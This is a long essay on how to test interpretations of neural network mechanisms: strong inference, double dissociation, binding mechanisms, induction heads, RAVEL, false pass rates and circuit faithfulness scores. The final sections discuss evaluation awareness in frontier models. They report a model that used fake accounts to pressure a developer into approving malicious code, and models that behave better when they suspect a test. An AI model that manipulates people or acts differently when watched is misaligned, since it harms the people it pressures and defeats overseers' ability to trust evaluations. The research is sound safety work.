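*Strong Inference* (Platt, 1964) recommended this way of working to all scientists. Platt thought that molecular biology and high-energy physics were advancing faster than other fields because their researchers habitually listed several hypotheses, designed an experiment in which every possible outcome would exclude at least one of them, and repeated the process with those that remained. One of his examples is benzene, a ring of six carbon atoms. If the bonds around the ring alternate between two kinds, there should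 be five different compounds with two substituents on the ring. If the bonds are all equivalent, there should be three. Chemists did not need precise measurements to decide between these hypotheses, because they could count the compounds, and they found three.

Platt took the idea of considering several hypotheses at once from the geologist T. C. Chamberlin, who had warned that people with a single explanation grow fond of it and start forcing the facts to fit. Platt also suggested asking which hypothesis an experiment could disprove. The Louvre patch could disprove only the hypothesis that the MLP's output doesn't affect the answer. Later critics objected that Platt had idealised the fields he admired. His method also works best when the hypotheses exclude one another, but mechanisms in a network can operate at the same time.

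Neuropsychologists use a related method called double dissociation. Patients with damage to Broca's area of the brain typically lose fluent speech but still understand language. This could be because speaking is harder than understanding, so any damage affects speech first. But patients with damage to Wernicke's area show the opposite pattern, which a difference in difficulty can't explain.

Schmidt and Biafora (2023), in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, describe precisely what this pattern excludes. Suppose that two measures both depend on a single process $s$, so that

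$$y_1 = f(s), \qquad y_2 = g(s),$$

and both functions increase with $s$. Any change that raises $y_1$ must have raised $s$, so it can't lower $y_2$. If one measure rises while the other falls, no single process of this kind can explain both. Neither measure has to drop to zero, which makes the argument easier to apply than one from a single dissociation. But researchers do have to know which direction of each measure means more of the process. Reversing one measure turns a dissociation into an association, as *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* points out.

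A double dissociation doesn't show that there are two separate modules. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, damaged a network that had no separate parts for abstract and concrete words. Damage to one pathway mainly impaired abstract words and damage to another mainly impaired concrete ones, yet random damage to either pathway could produce either deficit. Similarly, if removing one transistor from the Atari chip stopped only Donkey Kong and removing another stopped only Pitfall, that would be a double dissociation, but neither transistor would be "for" a game. Chater concludes that even a single dissociation is strong evidence if whole classes of model can't reproduce it. To find out whether they can, researchers have to work out what each model predicts.

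### Who loves what

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) followed this procedure to study how language models track which things belong together. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", a model answers "Ann". The prevailing account was that the model uses position, first working out that "pie" is in the second pair and then retrieving the person from that pair. Patching experiments with two or three groups of items had supported this account. Experiments with seven groups had also found some evidence for it, but position predicted the models' behaviour less well.

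Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote down three causal models, each with a single variable:

- Position: the variable holds the number of the pair that the question is about, and the model retrieves the answer from the pair with that number.
- Lexical lookup: the variable holds the word in the question, such as "Ann", and the model retrieves whatever the text pairs with that word.
- Direct pointer: the variable holds a reference to the answer's own token, and the model follows it. This works only if that token appears in the text. The paper calls this the reflexive mechanism.

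A transformer's architecture gives a reason why a network would use the pointer. Information flows only from left to right, so in "Tim loves tea", the state at "Tim" can't contain anything about "tea", and a lookup for "tea" would find no match there. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model needs another way to find the name.

All three accounts predict the right answer to an ordinary question, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated them by patching the state at the last token of one prompt into another. Their base prompt pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, in that order, and then asks what Tim loves. The normal answer is "tea". The table shows what each account predicts for three possible source prompts, all of which ask what Ann loves. The researchers used the last one. The other two show why simpler choices wouldn't have worked.

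| Pairs in the source prompt | Position | Lexical lookup | Direct pointer | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann ale, Joe jam, Pete pie, Tim tea | ale | ale | ale | tea |
| Joe jam, Ann ale, Pete pie, Tim tea | jam | ale | ale | tea |
| Joe ale, Ann pie, Pete jam, Tim tea | jam | ale | pie | tea |

If the source repeats the base list, every account predicts "ale". If the source moves Ann to second place, the positional account predicts "jam", because "jam" is in the second pair of the base prompt. The lexical and pointer accounts still predict "ale", because that is what Ann loves in the base prompt. In the last source, Ann loves pie. A lookup for "Ann" in the base prompt still finds "ale", but a pointer to "pie" leads to Pete's pair.

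The researchers patched the complete state, so they had no direction to train, but they had to choose the layer carefully. In later layers, the last token's state already contains the finished answer, and patching it copies that answer across. They used the last layer before this happened, which they identified separately for each of nine models.

### Results with twenty groups

The main experiments used 20 groups of items. Position almost completely determined the answer when the patch pointed to the first or last group, but accounted for only about 20% of answers when the patch pointed to the middle. Earlier studies could easily have missed this, because a list of two groups has no middle and a list of three has only one group there. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues varied the number of groups from 3 to 20, position became less reliable in the middle as the list grew.

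Lexical lookup and the pointer compensated for the gap, in proportions that depended on the question. With three items per group, the pointer mattered most when the answer came first in its group, and lexical lookup mattered most when the answer came last. This fits the left-to-right explanation. Some answers matched none of the predictions, but most of these came from groups close to the one that position predicted. The positional signal seemed blurred in the middle of the list.

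The researchers then combined the accounts into one model that predicts a score for the item in each group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\, \mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\, \mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\, \mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}.$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that position, lexical lookup and the pointer select. Each of the last two terms adds weight to only one group. The positional term is a bell curve centered on $i_P$, and its width $\sigma$ can vary along the list.

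To fit and test it, they ran 150 patches for each of the 8,000 combinations of $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and averaged the network's output probabilities for each combination. They fitted the weights on 70% of the combinations and held out the rest for validation and testing. The score measures how similar the predicted and actual probabilities are, where 1 is a perfect match.

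| Model | Answer first in its group | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without lexical lookup | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the pointer | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without position | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Blurred position only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

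The combined model averages 0.95. The exact position model, which represents the prevailing view, averages 0.44, below the 0.5 of a uniform guess. It puts all its probability on one group, so it gets no credit when the network favours a neighbouring one.

Comparing 0.95 with 0.44 overstates the case for extra mechanisms. A position-only model with the blur averages about 0.76, so a large part of the improvement comes from describing position better. The remaining improvement is still substantial, and each of the other two mechanisms makes a clear difference on the questions where one would expect it to. The combined model also has 44 fitted parameters, while the exact position model has none, but testing on combinations not used for fitting limits this advantage. Since the data are averages over 150 patches, the score doesn't measure how well the model predicts a single answer.

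### A pointer or the answer itself

The four-pair design did not rule out one rival to the pointer account. In that rival account, the patch carries the finished answer "pie" and the network repeats it, so both accounts predict "pie". Choosing an early enough layer made the rival unlikely but did not test it directly.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the source prompt so that Ann loves cod, which doesn't appear in the base prompt. If the patch carries the answer, the network should output "cod". If it carries a pointer, the network should output something else, because the base prompt has no "cod" to point to. They ran this test on questions whose answer comes first in its group, where the pointer had the most influence, and the network didn't output the absent answer.

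That result could also mean that the patch carried the answer but some other mechanism suppressed words that don't occur in the text. To check, the researchers repeated the patch one layer later, when the network had already retrieved the answer. A suppression mechanism in the remaining layers should have blocked the absent word there too.

| Account | Patch before retrieval | Patch one layer later |
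|---|---|---|
| The patch carries a pointer | Not "cod" | "cod" |
| The patch carries the answer | "cod" | "cod" |
| It carries the answer, and later layers suppress absent words | Not "cod" | Not "cod" |
| Observed | Not "cod" | "cod" |

Only the pointer account matches both results, although the later patch skips one layer and so would have missed a suppression mechanism that acted only within that layer. A further experiment provides some independent support. The researchers left the answer in the text but prevented the last token from attending to it, and the network again failed to produce it. Suppression of absent words wouldn't explain this, because the word was present.

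### Induction heads and function vectors

A researcher can make rival interpretations disagree by choosing suitable prompts. In an ablation experiment, choosing which components to ablate and which outcome to measure can do the same.

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Given "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", for instance, a model should answer "slow". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, are the main source of this ability. Researchers later found other attention heads whose outputs encode the task. Averaging these outputs over many prompts for one task gives a function vector. Adding this vector to a run can make the model perform the task even when the prompt contains no useful examples.

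In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored every head for each role and took the top 2% on each score. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and shared only 5% to 15% in the other five. But the scores were correlated, and function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

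As a result, ablating many heads with high induction scores also removes function-vector heads, and a fall in accuracy doesn't show which role mattered. Comparing the result with ablating random heads, as *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) does, doesn't solve this, because both accounts predict that induction heads will matter more than random ones. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ablated induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and then did the reverse. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt.

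| Ablated heads | Prediction if induction drives accuracy | Prediction if function vectors do | Result in models above 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, sparing top function-vector heads | Large fall | Same as random heads | About the same as random heads |
| Function-vector heads, sparing top induction heads | Same as random heads | Large fall | Large fall |

In the smallest model, the two kinds of head had similar effects, so the conclusion doesn't hold at every size. In larger models, induction heads might still contribute in a normal run, with function-vector heads compensating for them after the ablation. The result shows only that large models can do these tasks without the induction heads as long as the function-vector heads remain.

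The choice of outcome explains much of the conflict with earlier work. The 2022 study had measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On this measure, Yin and Steinhardt found the opposite pattern in models above 345 million parameters, where ablating induction heads did more damage than ablating function-vector heads. The gap shrank in larger models. Together, the two results come close to a double dissociation and are hard to reconcile with a single capacity for in-context learning that both kinds of head support.

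However, a higher value on the older measure may not always mean more in-context learning, because a change in the measure may reflect damage to something else. The 2022 study found that ablating most other heads raised the measure. The suggested reason is that damage to ordinary prediction leaves more tokens for which the earlier context can help.

Yin and Steinhardt also observed that many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training and lost them later. They consider two explanations. Induction heads may develop into function-vector heads, or function-vector heads may combine induction with another mechanism. The first explanation doesn't account for the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. Under the second, function-vector heads with low induction scores should matter less, but ablating them still did a lot of damage. Yin and Steinhardt suggest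 removing induction heads during training, which should hinder the development of function-vector heads if the first explanation is right.

### Changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

The tests so far check whether an intervention changes the answer as predicted. An account of what a component represents also implies that some answers should stay the same. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark based on this requirement, covering cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations.

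To test a feature that supposedly encodes a city's continent, they run a model on "Paris is in the continent of" and set the feature to the value it has in "Tokyo is a large city". The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". They then make the same change while the model completes "People in Paris speak", and the answer should still be "French". The Cause score is the proportion of answers about the target attribute that change as intended. The Iso score (for "isolation") is the proportion of answers about other attributes that stay correct, averaged over those attributes. The final score is their average:

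$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso}).$$

Huang and colleagues tested several methods on Llama 2 7B, using prompts that the model usually answers correctly. The table shows the results for the country attribute, on cities that weren't used to train the methods. The second row is for a version of distributed alignment search (DAS) that is also trained to leave other attributes unchanged.

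| Method | Cause | Iso | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 83.8% | 30.1% | 57.0% |
| DAS trained for both goals | 65.6% | 82.7% | 74.2% |
| SAE features | 70.0% | 40.4% | 55.2% |

A researcher who checked only whether the country changed would have chosen ordinary DAS, even though it also changed most of the other answers. Intervening on a correlated variable can produce a high Cause score, but it usually lowers the Iso score because it changes more than the country.

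An intervention that does nothing still averages about 50%, because its Cause score is near zero and its Iso score is nearly perfect. SAE features for a city's language came close to this, scoring 5.0% on Cause and 91.8% on Iso. Over all five types of entity, SAE features averaged 48.6% on new entities, so the average alone is no evidence that they isolated the attributes better than an intervention with no effect. Swapping the complete state averaged 40.5%. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, later adopted a form of the test that learns which features to transfer from Tokyo to Paris.

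All five methods that used labelled data had trouble changing a city's country without also changing its language, or changing its latitude and longitude separately. This suggests that the model itself links these attributes. If Llama 2 works out a city's language from its country, changing a feature that encodes only the country should change both, and a correct interpretation would get a low Iso score. The same problem arises when the benchmark requires Paris to remain in Europe after its country is changed to Japan. Before counting such changes as failures, a researcher has to decide whether the interpretation is that the model stores the attributes independently or that it derives one from another.

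### Mixtures, missing rivals and artificial inputs

Platt's method eliminates hypotheses until one remains, but the patching results in *Mixing Mechanisms* didn't eliminate any of the three hypotheses. If Gur-Arieh and colleagues had accepted only the mechanism that predicted the most frequent answer, they would have reported different mechanisms for different parts of the list and missed that all three operate together. When several mechanisms may contribute, researchers need to report how often each prediction was correct and test whether leaving one mechanism out makes the combined account worse.

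Even the proportions can be misleading, because the mechanisms interact. Lexical lookup had more influence and position had less when they selected groups close to each other, but lexical lookup had less influence when its group was close to the pointer's. The combined model scores high but leaves out these interactions because it only adds the mechanisms' contributions.

Researchers can detect a rival that nobody wrote down if they record answers that no account predicted. The unexplained answers in the middle of the list clustered around the positional prediction, which led to the idea of a blurred position. If they had been scattered at random, they would have suggested noise or damage from the patch. But this helps only with rivals whose predictions differ from those of the accounts already considered. It could not reveal the possibility that the patch carried a finished answer, because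 that rival predicted the same word as the pointer account. The researchers had to think of it before they could design the test with "cod".

Prompts that separate rivals are also unusual by design. In a normal run, position, lexical lookup and the pointer all select the same group. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made position agree with one of the others, the network consistently gave the answer that both selected. The 20% figure measures how often the network's answer follows position when the signals conflict, so it doesn't show how much position contributes to an ordinary answer.

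The lists were also artificial. The results held when the researchers varied the wording of each group, using 12 phrasings for each of two tasks. They also put filler sentences between the groups, up to about 10,000 tokens in total. The pattern was stable at first, but as they added more filler, lexical lookup lost influence and the positional signal became even more blurred. The proportions measured on bare lists are therefore a poor guide to how the same model retrieves a name from a long document.

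## Estimating how often a wrong interpretation would pass

A researcher who has chosen good controls and prompts may still not know whether a wrong interpretation would pass the test 5% or 60% of the time. They can find out directly by running the test on cases where the interpretation is false and counting the passes. Each run has to repeat every step that led to the original result, such as choosing a layer, training a direction and adjusting the strength.

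### Where to find wrong cases

One source of interpretations known to be wrong is networks whose mechanism people have built in. Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so a researcher knows what each component does and can test false claims about it. But compiled networks look unlike trained ones because most of their weights and activations are zero.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained networks to contain known mechanisms. They assigned each step of a program to a component of a small transformer, swapped that component's activations between two inputs, and penalised the network if its output differed from the program's output after the same swap. An earlier version of this method did not constrain the other components, and some of them influenced the output, so the planted circuit wasn't the whole mechanism.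 To prevent this, Gupta and colleagues also penalised any effect of swapping those components' activations. The collection contains 86 networks, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified IOI circuit. When the researchers set the activations of components outside a circuit to zero, the output still sometimes changed, which they took as a possible sign that the circuits are "not entirely true".

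Researchers can also get many wrong cases from a single known network by inventing false interpretations of it. The study of causal scrubbing that tried 24 orders for adding four digits did this. Of the 23 orders that differed from the program's, one had a perfect score, a false pass rate of about 4%. But that order changed none of the intermediate sums, so one could also call it a correct description, which would make the rate zero. Researchers should decide whether such cases count as wrong before they calculate the rate.

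A third source is a simulated rival, such as the vector made from the output weights of French words. When added after the last layer, this vector can only promote words. A researcher can make similar vectors for Spanish, Polish and other languages, run the full test on each, and count how many pass as representing the language of the context. They can do this in the same model they want to understand. However, this covers only one version of the rival, since a direction in the middle layers might promote French words less directly.

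### How many wrong cases to run

Suppose that none of 20 wrong cases passes. If the true false pass rate is $r$ and the cases are independent, the probability of this result is $(1-r)^{20}$. The highest rate that the result doesn't exclude at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n},$$

where $n$ is the number of cases. For $n = 20$ this is about 14%, so the researcher can claim a severity of only 0.86.

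| Wrong cases, none passing | Upper bound on the false pass rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A single pass raises the number of cases needed for a 5% bound from 59 to 93. For any number of passes, researchers can use the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard interval for proportions. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) use it in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* to estimate how often an interpretation and a network disagree. The interval's usual two-sided form gives an upper limit of 17% when there are no passes in 20 cases, because it reserves half of the 5% error for the lower limit.

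The cases also have to be independent. Sixty networks trained on the same program from different random starting points may all respond to the test in the same way, in which case they would provide little evidence about other programs.

### A separate rate for each rival

This example returns to the claim that a layer-10 MLP carries a landmark's city, and to the patch from the church in Marseille. The expected answer is "Marseille" in the city test and "France" in the country test. To calibrate the tests, the researcher trains 60 small networks for each of four mechanisms. All the counts below are invented.

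| What the network really does | Passes the city test | Passes the country test | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The MLP carries the city | 56 | 55 | 54 |
| The MLP carries the country | 2 | 57 | 2 |
| The MLP promotes the city's name | 58 | 3 | 3 |
| Any disturbance changes the answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The city test has an observed false pass rate of 3% against the country account and 97% against the account on which the MLP promotes a word. Pooling the three kinds of wrong network gives 60 passes in 180, or 33%, but this figure has no clear meaning because it depends on how many networks of each kind the researcher trained. With 600 networks of the last kind, none of which passed, the pooled rate would have been 8% for the same test. The researcher should therefore report each rate separately. The highest rate limits the claim, so passing the city test alone provides almost no evidence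 that the MLP carries a city rather than promoting a word.

Using both tests helps because each catches rivals that the other tends to miss. For any rival, the false pass rate for the two tests together can't exceed the rate for whichever test is stricter against that rival. The highest combined rate is now 3 in 60, with an upper bound of 12%, so the severity against every listed rival is at least 0.88. Rivals that the researcher didn't train networks for remain untested.

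### Tests that share a flaw

Two tests aimed at the same rival may add less than they seem to. The chance that a wrong interpretation passes both is

$$P(A \text{ and } B \mid \text{wrong}) = P(A \mid \text{wrong})\; P(B \mid A, \text{wrong}).$$

If two tests each have a false pass rate of 20%, their joint rate is 4% when their errors are independent and 20% when they pass exactly the same wrong interpretations. Makelov and colleagues' misleading direction, for instance, passed on new names for the same reason it passed on the training names. To estimate the joint rate, a researcher has to run both tests on the same set of wrong interpretations.

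Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, measured such shared errors in tests of circuits. They took 14 circuits, four from published studies of small pretrained language models and ten from InterpBench. They made many altered versions of the same size by swapping anywhere from one component to three quarters of the components for others outside the circuit. For each pair of circuits, they checked which one matched the full model's answers more often on new prompts (on one task, they counted valid answers instead), and whether the other had received a better faithfulness score.

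When the components outside the circuit received values from other prompts, the worse of two altered circuits scored higher in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs, depending on the task. When they received zeros, this happened in up to 70% of pairs. These are not exactly false pass rates, because "worse" here means reproducing the model's answers less well, and a circuit can reproduce those answers without being the model's mechanism.

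Geng and colleagues also used three faithfulness scores to compare circuits found by automatic search methods. In the pretrained models, the worse circuit scored better on all three in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons (8.5%). If the scores' errors were independent, their individual error rates would give about 3%. Most of the 1,354 mistakes were small, and only 144 reduced agreement with the model by 5 percentage points or more. Still, a researcher who treated three agreeing scores as three independent tests would have been overconfident.

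This is probably because all three scores come from the same runs, in which the circuit receives unusual inputs from the ablated components. A circuit that happens to work well on those inputs scores higher on all three. Supporting this explanation, restoring some of the original signals reversed the wrong preference in 96 of 100 selected cases, and the reversals held on new prompts. The researchers tried up to 50 sets of signals per case, so the result shows that the unusual inputs can cause the error but not how often they are the main cause.

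In the worst case, a false interpretation passes every test of a given kind, just as the true one does. Palumbo and colleagues discuss a network in which one part computes $1/x$ from a positive number $x$, and a false interpretation under which that part holds $x$ itself. Two inputs with the same $x$ also have the same $1/x$, so both interpretations permit the same swaps, and both get a perfect score under causal scrubbing and interchange interventions. The false pass rate against this rival is 100%, and more samples would measure that rate more precisely without lowering it. Requiring a linear readout of the part's value would help, because no linear function turns $1/x$ into $x$ for more than two values of $x$.

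### Published circuits against random ones

Researchers can't look up a trained network's true circuit, but they can check whether a random circuit would have passed. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) did this for four published circuits and two compiled with Tracr. The published circuits were IOI, induction, docstring, which completes the documentation of a Python function, and greater-than, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

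They began with three strict hypotheses:

- Equivalence: on a random input, the circuit is about as likely to outperform the full model as the reverse.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains is statistically unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality: every connection in the circuit matters more than a connection from a randomly added path.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
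|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

It is doubtful that the docstring circuit passed, since the paper's appendix lists only the induction and Tracr circuits as minimal. About half of the connections in the greater-than circuit and a fifth of those in the IOI circuit were unnecessary.

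The passes are weaker evidence than the failures. A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests if the data don't reveal a discrepancy, and a small dataset seldom will. One Tracr network had only six test inputs. The equivalence test couldn't run on the Tracr circuits because they perform identically to their networks, so Shi and colleagues counted them as passing by design. They didn't study how often these tests miss a real discrepancy, and the severity of a pass depends on that rate.

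Two more lenient tests compared each circuit with 100 random ones, which the researchers built from random paths between the network's input and output. A published circuit passed the first test if it was more faithful than at least 90% of the random ones. The IOI and greater-than circuits passed even against random circuits 90% of the model's size, and the other two passed against random circuits 30% of its size. A published circuit passed the second test if removing it did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. All four passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the model, but the docstring circuit failed when they came from the whole model.

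These results make it very unlikely that the published circuits are arbitrary collections of connections. But random paths rarely form a working mechanism, so they are easy to outperform. Geng and colleagues' altered circuits, which keep part of a working circuit, are a harder comparison.

### What a confidence sequence guarantees

Researchers often watch a score while the experiment runs and stop when it looks good. An ordinary 95% confidence interval doesn't allow for this, because it holds only for a sample size fixed in advance. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes confidence sequences instead. These give an interval $C_n$ after every run $n$, such that

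$$P(\theta \in C_n \text{ for every } n \ge 1) \ge 0.95.$$

Here $\theta$ is the average score over stated distributions of inputs and interventions. The researcher can check the interval as often as they like and stop at any time. They can also sample more of the interventions they expect to fail, if they weight the results to recover the original average.

Asiaee applied the method to IOI circuits in GPT-2 small. The score was recovery, with values below 0 counted as 0 and values above 1 counted as 1.

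| Attention heads in the circuit | Estimated recovery | Runs needed to establish at least 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 104 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 104 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 |

Each certificate gives a sound statistical guarantee about sampling error in the average score, but it doesn't establish whether a wrong interpretation would have scored lower. For example, if someone claimed that the circuit consisted of exactly 13 heads, a recovery of at least 0.90 would be no evidence against the three-head account, which reached the same threshold almost as quickly.

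The choice of interventions can matter more than the number of runs. In a second experiment, Asiaee simplified a network that recognises handwritten digits by keeping a random 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The test replaced some of the kept units' activations with their values on another image, in both the original and the simplified network. It then checked whether the two networks gave the same answer. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, they agreed 95.4% of the time, and 249 runs were enough to certify agreement of at least 90%. When the chance was 50%, they agreed only 52.1% of the time.

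A random half of the units is a very poor interpretation of how the network works, yet it would pass the milder test. Asiaee recommends reporting results for several intervention distributions, from weak to strong. To judge severity, the researcher should also know how poor interpretations score under each distribution.

### Averages and worst cases

An interpretation can do well on average and still be badly wrong on a small group of inputs. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for such inputs by pairing each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 others that supplied the replacement activations. For each of the million pairs, they measured the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the circuit's, which is 0 when the two are identical.

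| Circuit | Mean | 95th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 3.77 | 5.31 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 6.66 | 12.07 |
| IOI | 5.15 | 7.99 | 14.64 |

The IOI circuit's worst cases often involved a kiss or a necklace, which suggests that components outside the circuit contribute when the sentence has a romantic object. Seven of the docstring circuit's ten worst cases used the same replacement prompt, whose parameter "file" leaked into the answer. The greater-than circuit did better. Its top answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases. This test was harsher than those in the original studies because the replacement prompts could differ from the main prompt in more ways.

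The largest of 59 independent divergences exceeds the 95th percentile with 95% confidence, since the chance that all 59 fall below that percentile is $0.95^{59}$, or just under 5%. The divergence could still be much larger on up to one input in twenty.

The average is the right measure for a claim that a circuit accounts for most of a behaviour. It isn't enough to support a claim that the circuit is *the* mechanism, because a consistent group of failures is strong evidence of another mechanism, however good the average is.

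### When the test fails

A failed test doesn't automatically refute the interpretation. If steering with the French direction leaves the answer in English, the direction may not represent the language of the context. But the researcher may also have steered at the wrong layer or too weakly, or the program that identifies the answer's language may have made mistakes. The prediction relied on the interpretation and on the assumptions that the layer was right, the steering was strong enough and the program was accurate, so the failure shows only that at least one of these is false. Philosophers call this the Duhem problem, after Pierre Duhem.

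A positive control narrows the possibilities by running the same procedure where it ought to succeed.

| Possible fault | Positive control |
|---|---|
| The place | Patch in the complete state from a French prompt at the same layer and positions |
| The strength | Steer there, at the same strength, with a direction whose effect is already known |
| The measurement | Score answers that are definitely in French |

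If the complete state from a French prompt doesn't change the language either, the failure isn't evidence against the direction in particular. If all three controls succeed, a wrong interpretation becomes the most likely explanation for the failure. The known effect should be about as large as the one the researcher expects. Eftekharizadeh's method found a group of components that accounted for 91% of a planted cue's effect, but that doesn't show it could find an effect of 1%.

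Some ablation methods can remove the signal that a test needs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes a result that was significant when ablated components received values from other prompts but not when they received zeros or averages. With zeros, the circuits' accuracy fell to between 33% and 51%, and with averages the effect was close to zero, which left little to measure. A direct comparison of the methods found no difference that remained significant after correction for multiple tests, so significance under only one method was not evidence that the methods disagreed.

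Positive controls can also show how strongly a failure counts against an interpretation. In the invented example, 54 of the 60 networks that carried the city passed both tests, so a correct interpretation fails 10% of the time. Networks that promote a word fail 95% of the time. A failure is therefore 9.5 times as probable if the MLP promotes a word as if it carries the city. If only 24 of the 60 correct cases had passed, the ratio would be about 1.6, and a failure would be very weak evidence against the interpretation.

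After a failure, the researcher can reasonably correct the intervention strength and try again, but the second attempt counts as part of the test, just as the search through 40 directions did. To avoid underestimating how often a wrong interpretation would pass, the researcher has to allow wrong interpretations the same number of attempts.

### From small networks to large ones

The networks in InterpBench are very small, and each carries out one algorithm, whereas a language model does many things at once. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that results on these networks may not transfer, but they argue that a method that can't find the right circuit in them won't give faithful results on the most advanced language models.

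This argument is plausible but not conclusive, because planting can create its own difficulties. The planted networks had unusually small gradients, which Gupta and colleagues suggest may be why some gradient-based methods did badly on them. These methods might work better on naturally trained networks.

Geng and colleagues' results allow a direct comparison, though their pretrained models are also small. The table gives the share of pairs in which the main faithfulness score ranked the worse circuit higher. The figures for altered circuits are calculated from their published counts.

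| Replacement value | Altered circuits, pretrained | Altered circuits, planted | Found by search, pretrained | Found by search, planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From other prompts | 5.7% | 3.1% | 18.0% | 8.7% |
| Average | 15.5% | 6.0% | 27.6% | 12.0% |
| Zero | 32.1% | 33.2% | 41.2% | 28.9% |

The error rate was higher in the pretrained models in five of the six comparisons, often about twice as high. The two groups also differed in their tasks and circuits, and Geng and colleagues don't attribute the gap to size alone. The rates varied even more within a group. With zeros, they ranged from 8% to 70% across the ten planted networks, so we can't apply a single rate to a larger model.

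A high false pass rate in a small network is more useful than a low one if its cause also exists in large networks. For example, an MLP with more neurons than output dimensions leaves room for misleading directions at any size. A low rate is harder to rely on because a large model may contain backups and overlapping features that the small networks lacked. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by inserting simulated rivals into the large model, but the resulting rate applies only to the rivals they thought to simulate.

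## Testing interpretations of frontier models

Interpretations of frontier models, the most capable models of their day, are harder to test than interpretations of most of the networks discussed so far, because nobody knows the true mechanisms to check them against. For *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained copies of Claude models to describe activations in words, then used the descriptions to look for cases where a model suspected a test without mentioning it. They acknowledge that they can't compare these descriptions with the truth, because nobody can observe what a model believes. Instead, they checked that signs of suspicion were more common on test transcripts than on real conversations, and less common after they rewrote a test to be more realistic. A method that only detected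 artificial-sounding text would also have passed this check.

Most outsiders can't intervene on frontier models because they don't have the weights. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, received an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January. It found no egregious misalignment, but the model's outputs often mentioned that it might be in a test, so Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments. In *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Ivanov quotes this from Anthropic's system card, the report a developer publishes about a new model, and guesses that Apollo had no access to the model's internals.

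The behaviours that worry people are also rare. If a model does nothing wrong in 100 test scenarios, its true rate of misconduct could still be as high as 3%, by the formula for wrong cases in the previous section. A model with millions of users could therefore misbehave often even though researchers found no cases to study.

### Good behaviour under test

The claim that a model behaves better because it recognises an evaluation matters for safety, since test results would then overstate how well the model will behave in use. The question arose in 2026 after Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code during an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether the improvement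 came from better training or from awareness of the evaluation. Reliable tests matter more when misconduct is harder to catch in use, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports signs that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

The claim is that some internal state represents the situation as a test and that this state makes misconduct less likely. Evidence that a model often mentions a test and also behaves well is not enough to establish this, because careful reasoning might produce both without either causing the other.

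### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports steering experiments on this claim. The researchers chose 14 directions that might represent or support awareness of being evaluated. Ten were SAE features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four were computed from pairs of prompts, for example by subtracting the activations on "The following is a real scenario" from those on "The following is a fictional scenario".

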